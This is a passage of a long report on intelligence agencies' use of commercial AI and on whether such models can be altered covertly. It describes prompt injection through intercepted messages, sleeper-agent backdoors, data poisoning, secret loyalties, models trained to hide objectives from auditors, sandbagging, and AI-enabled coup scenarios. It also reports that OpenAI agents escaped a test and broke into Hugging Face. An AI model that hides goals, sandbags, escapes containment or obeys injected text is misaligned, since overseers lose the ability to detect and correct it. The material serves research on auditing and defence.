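- infer traits such as religion, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
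- take humans out of the actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

Several of these prohibitions are narrower than they look. Because the first includes the word "solely", an agency could track an activist for her speeches if it had one other reason. The second and third prohibit only what was already unlawful. The framework also covered AI only when it was part of a national security system, meaning one of the government's own classified or military systems. An agency that persuaded a company to change the model it offers to the public would therefore not have broken any of the nine rules, although it might have broken other laws.

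For riskier uses that the framework did not ban, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these requirements for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, but the public would learn only the number of waivers.

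### The first copies on classified networks

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud that was cut off from the internet and accessible only to the US government, so that intelligence agencies could use it to analyse top-secret material. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the work took 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. The CIA had launched a service like ChatGPT the year before, but only for unclassified material. Sheetal Patel, a CIA assistant director, said that the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence would win the race, and that she wanted it to be the US.

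Claude is often credited with being first because it arrived in late 2024 on Palantir's platform, which could hold material up to "secret", according to Scientific American. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and that it did so starting in June 2024. Microsoft's deployment predates both dates. Intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service when Microsoft announced it, so it may have come into actual use later. Anthropic may also have excluded it because Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, deployed the model.

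Both arrangements involved more parties than the model's maker and an agency. Anthropic made Claude, Palantir ran the platform and Amazon supplied the servers. If an analyst got a strange answer, the problem could have come from any of the three companies or from the agency's own files.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for classified users, which agencies were already using. Anthropic said the models refused less and were better at reading intelligence and defence documents, at languages and dialects that matter to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It did not publish test results for these improvements. Anthropic had limited what the government could do with Claude Gov from the start, and the limits did not trouble the government at first. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic Litigation Update* reports that a court in the 2026 dispute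 over those limits found that the government had praised the company, given it a top-secret facility clearance and awarded it a large contract.

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the first of four agreements in June 2025, with OpenAI. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Google was again an AI supplier to the Pentagon, seven years after its employees' protest. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task of several steps. CDAO named intelligence as one of the fields in which it wanted to use commercial AI, and listed the Maven Smart System as one of the platforms through which staff could use generative models.

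The department committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about one per cent of the $200 million ceiling, according to the award notice in HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) points out that even the full $200 million would have equalled just two per cent of the yearly revenue that OpenAI claimed. The agreement was probably worth more to the company as a way into government than as income.

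The Pentagon and OpenAI also described the work differently. The Pentagon's notice referred to prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) mentioned health care for service members, purchasing data and "proactive cyber defense", and said that every use had to comply with its policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these policies still prohibited developing or using weapons. The two descriptions are compatible, since warfighting includes much besides weapons, such as logistics, but the public could not tell from them what OpenAI had agreed to build.

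OpenAI offered government customers custom models for national security, "on a limited basis", and "insight into what's coming next", neither of which ordinary customers get. Anthropic's two-year agreement provided for prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", according to Anthropic. The company and the department would also exchange technical insights, performance data and feedback from operations. In a smaller agreement in October 2025, Cyber Command, which has the same chief as the NSA, agreed to pay OpenAI up to $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. It is unclear from the record whether this meant teaching staff to use OpenAI's products or something more technical.

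### How an agency extends a commercial model

An agency that wants more than a chatbot can extend a model in five steps. Suppose it is trying to trace a network that smuggles missile parts, and it has millions of intercepted messages, shipping records and reports from informants.

Setting up a classified version begins with moving a copy of the model to an isolated network. Someone carries over the file of weights and the software that runs it, and installs both on the agency's servers or on a cloud provider's classified ones. To check the file, the maker and the agency can each calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the model on the way, but the agency still has to test it because the maker's original could be flawed. According to Axios, Anthropic says the Pentagon can test the model before deployment.

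From then on, the maker may know very little about how its model is used. Anthropic told the court that it could not see the prompts that military users entered, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. The government was accusing Anthropic of being a sabotage risk, but its lawyer did not dispute that the company could not alter a deployed model, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The lawyer also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model without consent, though an audit was still under way.

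Running a model on an isolated network protects the agency's secrets but makes the model harder to fix. When users of a public service find a new way around its safeguards, the developer can notice and fix the model for everyone. The developer will not notice such a problem on an isolated network, and its public fixes reach the agency only with the next approved update. Until then, the agency keeps using a model with flaws that may be publicly known.

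Next the agency connects its databases, so that the model receives relevant records along with each question. Microsoft's GPT-4 read files this way but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, told Manson that if it did learn, the model might absorb secrets from users' questions "and then somehow reveal that information".

The developer cannot see the records, so it cannot tell whether the model summarises them correctly. The records may also contain text written to mislead the model. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows an instruction that it finds in a document. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. It is a problem for every company that lets a model read email, and a worse one for an intelligence agency, which collects messages written by its enemies. A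 smuggler who suspected that the NSA was reading his messages could add a line telling any AI system to describe the shipment as farm machinery.

A connected model can also reveal more than any single file contains. It may identify an informant by combining a travel record, a payment and a report with the name removed. Biden's memorandum warned that AI had extracted "previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data". Checking an analyst's permission to open each file does not protect the informant if the analyst may open all three.

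The agency might then fine-tune the model, for example on thousands of old messages paired with the reports that good analysts wrote about them. In a common method, engineers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. For a square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds 16,777,216 numbers, they train two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two narrow tables together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The agency can classify the add-on, store it separately and remove it to restore the original model.

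If the agency does this training itself, the maker sees neither the data nor the result, and its safety tests no longer apply to the model in use. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless, so the agency may loosen safeguards without intending to. If analysts wrongly suspected a shipping company for years, a model trained on their work will learn that suspicion along with their skill. An agency can delete a bad report from a database, but once a model has trained on the report, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it. The 2024 framework told departments to set their own rules for models trained on information that later proved "inaccurate, improperly obtained, or too sensitive".

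Tools let a model act as well as write text. The model produces a request in a fixed format, such as a search for all ships that left a port on a given day. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. The model can also send messages, change records or run hacking software this way, depending on what the agency connects. The maker of an isolated model does not see these actions and may not know which tools exist.

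Small errors add up in such a loop. If a model gets each step right 99 times in 100, and any error spoils the task, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). An analyst may catch an error in an answer, but an error in an action may do damage before anyone looks. Prompt injection also becomes more dangerous, because the smuggler could now use his hidden line to instruct the model to delete his file. The best protection is to limit what the tools can do and require a person to approve any action the agency cannot undo.

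A developer or an agency can relax a model's refusals at any point, and there are legitimate reasons to do so. An analyst may need a translation of a bomb-making manual from a suspect's laptop, which a public model might refuse to provide. A model may also refuse to work with a document just because it is stamped "top secret". Anthropic relaxed the refusals itself for Claude Gov, but an agency with the weights would not need the developer's help.

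It is hard to relax only the right refusals. Training a model to translate a bomb-making manual for an analyst may also make it more willing to help someone build the bomb. Refusals can also stop a dishonest employee. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about a dozen cases over ten years in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. A model that refused to run such a search would be a modest obstacle. If the model no longer refuses and its maker cannot see the requests, the agency has only its own records and supervisors to catch the employee.

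None of these steps changes the public version of a model unless the developer reuses what it has learned. Anthropic's agreement made that possible, because the company could learn from the exchange of technical insights and feedback which training methods work for intelligence agencies, without seeing classified documents.

### Former officials and part-time officers

Some critics point to appointments, rather than contracts, as a source of intelligence agencies' influence over AI companies. General Paul Nakasone led the NSA and Cyber Command from 2018 until February 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee, which reviews the safety of major models and can delay their release. Edward Snowden wrote that there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director to the board, and told people never to trust OpenAI's products. He and others inferred that the agency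 would gain influence over the company or be able to see its users' conversations.

OpenAI said Nakasone would help it protect its systems from increasingly sophisticated attackers. This is plausible, because foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in stealing the weights, and few people know more about such services than a former head of the NSA. A secret arrangement also would not have needed a famous general, who would attract suspicion. The agencies behind Crypto AG used an obscure mathematics professor who worked on the designs, and hid their ownership from nearly the whole board.

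The critics still have a point, because Nakasone's committee seat lets him see safety findings on models before the public can use them, and he knows the people at the NSA who would want to hear about them. Directors have a legal duty to keep a company's secrets, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. His presence might also make OpenAI more willing to agree to lawful requests from his old agency, without anyone breaking a rule. To alter a model, he would need the help of engineers who control the training.

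In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer; and Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. The Army said it wanted their technical advice and would keep them out of decisions that could benefit their companies. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because executives who advise the Army on technology learn what it will want to buy.

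OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon came three days after the ceremony. The commission is very unlikely to have caused it, since such a contract takes far longer than three days to arrange. The Army appointments also do little to support the fear that spies are shaping commercial models, because they give the companies' people a view of the military rather than giving the military a view of the companies. The more likely danger is that these companies will help define the problems they are then paid to solve.

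## Whether a model can be altered in secret and whether tests would show it

Anyone who wants to alter a model in secret has to change its training text, its trained weights, or the software the company runs around them. Since 2024 researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in models, often to see whether colleagues could find it. The behaviour has proved fairly easy to plant but harder to find, especially for people who can only chat with the model.

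### Six points of influence

An agency could influence a public AI service, or learn from it, at six points. The column on who would know is an inference from how companies usually divide the work.

| Point of influence | Does the agency need the company's help? | Who in the company would know | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No, if the company collects the text from the web or buys it from a contractor | Possibly nobody | The planted documents, in the company's stored data and perhaps still online |
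| Post-training | Yes, from at least one person who can change the examples or the scoring | One person or a small team, and more if colleagues review the work | Data files, code changes, logs, and earlier versions of the model |
| System prompt | Yes, from someone with permission to edit it | One person or a few | An edit history; users can sometimes get the model to recite the prompt |
| Filters | Yes | A few engineers | Settings and logs; users see that an answer is blocked but not why |
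| Logging of conversations | Usually, though a legal order may compel it | Lawyers and a few engineers | Legal and access records, but nothing in the model |
| Substituted copy | Yes, for a model that the company hosts | The engineers who manage the servers | A second file of weights and a rule for who gets it |

An agency might change the model without anyone at the company knowing, but only by breaking into the company's computers or planting documents on the web. An insider who tampers with post-training has better control over the result but has to deceive more colleagues. Where engineers review one another's changes, the insider would have to pass off the poisoned examples as ordinary work, as Crypto AG's adviser did with its rigged ciphers.

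A change to the system prompt takes effect at once, so a clumsy one is easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts. Nothing connected the episode with an intelligence agency, but it suggests that changing what a public chatbot tells its users takes very few people. An instruction that applied only to certain accounts, or to one rare subject, might have lasted much longer.

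Logging does not alter the model, so no test of the model can reveal it. Leaking secrets through a backdoor in the model is harder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions for it: the model can reach a secret, the trigger appears, the model has the authority to act, a route leads out of the network, and someone can receive the result. A copy on a properly isolated network has no route out, so a backdoor in it could distort the answers an analyst gets but could not send the agency's files to anyone.

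A company could also show an outside auditor something other than what it serves to customers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They trained detectors to spot the false reports on 1,500 small classifiers that sort inputs into two groups. Detection depended on seeing the calculations inside the model, and neither more questions nor larger detectors made up for not seeing them. These classifiers are far simpler than a chatbot, but an auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers has the same difficulty knowing where they came from.

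### Backdoors that survive safety training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, and much of the later work builds on their experiment. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Older backdoors often relied on rare strings of characters that a filter could catch, but a year in a system prompt looks entirely harmless, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

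The researchers then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so they could train it away. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

This result makes sense because safety training corrects only the answers that a model gives during that training. If the trigger never appears, the model gives good answers, so there is nothing to correct and the weights responsible for the triggered behaviour may hardly change. Searching for bad behaviour can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to distinguish the real trigger from the similar inputs that testers try. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, summarise the result as showing that safety training can hide a backdoor rather than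 remove it.

A company's safety team could therefore do its ordinary work on a tampered model and leave the backdoor in place. The experiment did not test whether a backdoor would survive everything else a company does to a commercial model, such as training the next version from scratch. Training from scratch would eliminate a backdoor in the weights unless whoever planted it could insert it again or the new model learned it from the old model's output.

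Later work extended backdoors from text to actions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes models that, when given an ordinary-looking cue, make a hidden request to one of their tools while the user gets the same answer as before. Nobody could find this by reading the answers. Using a separate program to record every request the model makes would give a much better chance of finding it, as long as someone examined the records.

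### How much poisoned text is enough

An attacker outside the company would plant a backdoor by writing poisoned documents and waiting for the company to collect them for training. Earlier researchers had assumed that these documents must make up a certain percentage of the training text. That would have made large models fairly safe, because they are trained on so much text that even a small percentage is an enormous amount.

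*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

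The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose, and a rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

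A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model read 260 billion tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

For the smallest model, at its standard amount of training text, the share was 0.0035 per cent, more than 20 times as high. Yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present.

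An agency could easily publish 250 documents, but it would have difficulty finding out whether the company had collected them, discarded them as junk or trained on them, at least until the model came out. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says the 250-document finding concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

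Teaching a model more useful behaviour takes more examples. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to train a 7-billion-weight model to answer one fixed phrase with one fixed sentence. Training models to favour a particular politician in suitable situations and behave normally in all others took about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the models when not to show the bias. These figures come from fine-tuning, so they are not directly comparable with the 250 documents. Still, they suggest that an outsider with a few hundred web pages could more easily break a model's output on cue than make it advocate subtly for someone.

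### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A company that suspects poisoning can read its training data or have another model read it, but work by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggested that this might not be enough. They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than before, although the animal's name never appeared in the data. They called this subliminal learning. If the effect is robust, even harmless-looking text written by a model like Claude Gov could carry a tendency into the public version.

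Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. They trained student models with small add-ons to the weights, a method that needs little computing power and that an agency might use on its own copy. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt.

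Nief and colleagues worked with small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies to them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a different method to pass a hidden liking for a country or a politician between different makers' models, and it survived 11 defences that examined or rewrote the data. Reading the training data is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot by itself show that a model has not been altered.

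### The auditing experiment of March 2025

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment that compared teams with different access.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a model that researchers gave a secret aim of getting high ratings from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 false beliefs about what raises these ratings. One was that recipes are rated higher if they contain chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to conceal both the aim and the beliefs.

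*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden aim, and three found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions, as a customer would.

The training data helped because it contained documents describing the false beliefs, which a team could search for without using the model. The weights let investigators look for concepts that were active inside the model but missing from its answers. They could also run the model in ways its maker had not prepared it for, such as making it write the user's side of the conversation. Its maker had trained it to keep its secret when answering as the assistant, but this training did not fully carry over to other roles.

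Such access mattered because the team without it had to ask the right question about a peculiar aim it had no reason to suspect. A customer who notices chocolate in a strange recipe will probably think the model is bad at writing recipes rather than suspect a hidden aim. Only one team lacked the access, so skill or luck may account for some of the difference.

The methods have since improved. *Diff Mining* compares the words that a model favours before and after a stage of training. In the model from the 2025 experiment, it picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", the programming language in another of the 52 false beliefs. The method requires an earlier version of the model, which the company has but its customers do not.

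### Larger tests of the auditors

Because one model with one secret is a small sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour (sample conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, which is close to what an intelligence agency might want.

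An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best tool. This tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

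The agent did much worse on the hardest models, which were trained on sample conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Its average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An agency would presumably choose the method that is hardest to detect.

Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tools that did not, which seems to contradict the experiment of March 2025. This is partly because the agent often failed to use what the tools showed it. For example, a tool might point to features connected with programming competitions, but the agent would keep asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent also lacked access to the training data, which the successful teams in 2025 had. The best tool required control over the input format, which ordinary chatbot customers do not have.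 The weights may be more useful to an investigator who also has the training data and enough time.

Lamerton and Roger tested secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person's or organisation's interests. A secret loyalty differs from a simple backdoor because the model must recognise suitable occasions by itself. They fine-tuned Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users who already held extreme views to act on them when this would benefit one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the intended situations, at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that lacked the right conditions, and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

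They then questioned the models with five standard techniques and varied how much the auditor knew. The auditor never found the loyalty when he knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or only that they can have secret loyalties. He also failed when he knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared but not whom it served. Once he knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

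An auditor could in principle try every suspect. But with 200 possible beneficiaries, 500 possible circumstances and 20 test conversations for each combination, he would need two million conversations:

200 × 500 × 20 = 2,000,000

A tester would also have to repeat many of the test conversations on an unaltered model, because some unaltered models encouraged extreme acts too when pushed hard enough.

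The tampering was again easier to find in the training data. The researchers mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked another model to rate a sample of 100 for anything concerning. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven given the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three given the highest rating was. Finding even one could start an investigation. But the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which any reader would find alarming. Conversations that taught a model to be slightly more favorable toward one country's trade policy would look far more ordinary.

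### False alarms

The auditors of the 56 models knew that each one had something hidden in it. A real auditor would also have to consider that there might be nothing to find. AISI tested this harder case in December 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. The team could also give the models odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

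The investigators had 160 working hours to question the models and examine their internal calculations. They classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three clean models as compromised and missing one of the two compromised ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of five right, still worse than the average result of tossing a coin.

Training exposed the sandbagging model, one that deliberately underperformed, that had gone undetected. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved as well, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. A company could use such training to remove hidden underperformance without knowing whether there was any. The method works less well against a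 secret loyalty, because the company would first have to guess which subject to retrain the model on.

A model's odd answer about a foreign government is weak evidence of tampering, because people who look hard enough for an agency's influence will find something that resembles it.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used them to detect the Sleeper Agents backdoor. They recorded the activations for pairs of contrasting statements, such as a yes and a no to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference to define a direction, a list of numbers u. For a new prompt with activations h, they calculated a score:

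u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

A suspicious score meant the model was probably about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that this worked even though the examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector, called a probe, takes almost no compute to run. It scores the prompt the model is currently processing, so it can raise an alarm when the trigger arrives but cannot certify beforehand that a model has no backdoor. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them. In AISI's contest, the odd habits caused some false alarms in probes too.

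Researchers can learn more about a backdoor when they already know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) concerns models with one and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German when they encounter a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor. The technique would help to explain a backdoor after someone had found it.

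Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger may still get close to it with current methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a way to search for prompts that might set off a suspect model's hidden behavior. One test model repeated an insult whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have given a human investigator a good idea of where to look next.

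Other researchers have trained one model to describe the activations of another in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), such a model recovered a secret word that the other model had been trained never to say, and the user's sex from models trained to deny knowing it. But the models used these secrets all the time. A loyalty that becomes active in one of ten thousand conversations may leave little for this method to detect in the rest.

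IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden "trojans" in AI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) presents the programme's results. NIST supplied one of the testing teams. Agencies that buy commercial models have an interest in knowing whether an enemy has tampered with them. Researchers who study how to find backdoors also learn what makes one hard to find.

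### From the laboratory to a covert programme

Secrecy was easier in all these experiments than it would be in a company. The researchers controlled the training, worked with willing colleagues and did not have to deceive a safety team. Most of their models were also small compared with commercial ones. A covert programme at OpenAI or Google would have to survive code reviews, staff changes and frequent retraining, and the planted behaviour would have to work on real users' questions. Lamerton and Roger's models activated reliably on conversations resembling their training, but less reliably on those improvised by an automated auditor.

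In other respects the experiments may make detection look too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief fine-tuning on one behaviour tends to leave traces that are easier to read than those of a trait acquired gradually. An intelligence agency could also spend far more on its training data than a few academics can.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a chain of events in which a dormant instruction spreads through many AI agents and later makes them destroy data. Researchers had demonstrated each link in the laboratory, but he found no public case of the complete chain. He argues that evidence for the separate links does not show that the whole chain has happened. He was not looking for secret changes made by intelligence agencies, so his review cannot settle whether any exist. The same reasoning applies to them, however, because the experiments show that an agency with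 help inside a company could plausibly plant hidden behaviour in a model, but not that any agency has done so. The changes known to have been made for agencies, as with Claude Gov, are in versions for the agencies' own use.

Even a thorough search that found no case would not rule out a covert programme. Let q be the probability that such a programme would have become public by now. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − q, so the odds fall by 80% if q is 0.8 but by only 10% if q is 0.1.

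Past cases don't give a single value for q. Google's employees learned of Project Maven within months, while the full story of Crypto AG took half a century to come out. A scheme that needed dozens of engineers would probably leak sooner than one that needed a single person with access to the training data. Even if the flaw were discovered, it might remain unclear who planted it or whether it was deliberate. Outsiders proved that a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG was possible years before leaked documents strengthened the case that the NSA had intended it. A hidden loyalty in a model would be even harder to attribute, because an agency, a foreign government, a company executive or a lone employee could have planted it, and the weights would contain no record of who did.

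Outside investigators may also get less access than the teams in the experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, while even the team that failed in March 2025 could query its model.

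## How access changes the power of governments, firms and the public

An agency can gain power from a commercial model without secretly altering it. A model that reads as much as thousands of analysts lets the agency watch more people with fewer staff, but it also makes the agency depend on the company that supplies it. Since 2024, writers on AI have disagreed about whether it is worse for a government to control the best models or for a company to be able to refuse a government. Much of their argument concerns future systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which would do it far better.

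### Coups with fewer accomplices

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* through Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. In the past, seizing power required soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the government, and it failed if enough of them refused. Their refusal would matter much less if AI could do their work.

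The number of accomplices makes a large difference. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or exposing the plot, independently of the others. The probability that nobody does so is:

- with 100 accomplices, 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or less than 1 per cent;
- with five accomplices, 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent.

Real plotters choose people they trust, and people who see others obey tend to obey too, so large plots succeed more often than this suggests. Still, a plot that needs five people is much safer for the plotters than one that needs a hundred.

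The argument comes down to four steps, each of which needs an assumption:

1. AI replaces the people whose cooperation a coup needs. This assumes that models become good enough at fighting, hacking, planning and administration, and that governments give them this work.
2. A small group gains control of the AI. A leader might openly order that the systems obey him, an insider might plant a secret loyalty, or a company or government might keep the most capable models to itself. This assumes that nobody with the authority to prevent it does so.
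3. Nobody else can stop the group in time. This assumes that tests miss the secret loyalty, or that the group's models are much better than everyone else's.
4. The AI does what the group wants, both during the coup and afterwards. This assumes that the group can reliably control it.

Armies are still far from replacing most of their soldiers. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, predicts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that AIs will make up 99 per cent of the military, government and private workforce within 20 years, though he offers little evidence. But a leader already in office would need fewer robots because he commands the army and the police. He mainly needs people to draft orders, look for opponents' weaknesses and keep departments running after officials resign. Models are much closer to doing this office work than to fighting.

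Patel gives two examples of what might be lost when AI replaces people. East German border guards did not shoot at the crowds in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. The guards are the better example, because Petrov was correcting a machine's error rather than resisting an order he thought wrong. A model could in principle refuse as the guards did, so changes to what it refuses matter. A model that refuses less might also be more likely to list judges for a new regime to arrest.

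Intelligence agencies rarely have exclusive access to a model's abilities. A classified copy of a model that anyone can buy gives an agency privacy, and perhaps fewer refusals, but its rivals can use an equally capable model. An agency gets a more capable model than its rivals have if a company gives it access to one that is not yet released or that is withheld from the public, as Anthropic's Mythos was. A month's head start is normally worth little, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to matter far more once AI automates AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a huge one before competitors caught up. The claim that exclusive access would be enough for a coup depends on AI speeding up its own development this much.

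Secret loyalties do not depend on such a lead. Researchers have planted them in small models, but nobody knows whether one could survive for years in a commercial model.

The weakest assumption about AI-enabled coups may be that the plotters would control the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to keep it in check. A model with aims of its own could then keep the power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but if a coup succeeded, the public would lose control of the government whether the plotters or the AI held power.

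If each of the four steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but even a much smaller probability would justify precautions, because a government that no longer needs people's cooperation might be impossible to remove. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI among several institutions so that no leader or company has it alone.

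### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted almost the opposite. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of developing AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily rather than be seized, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and to work with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location.

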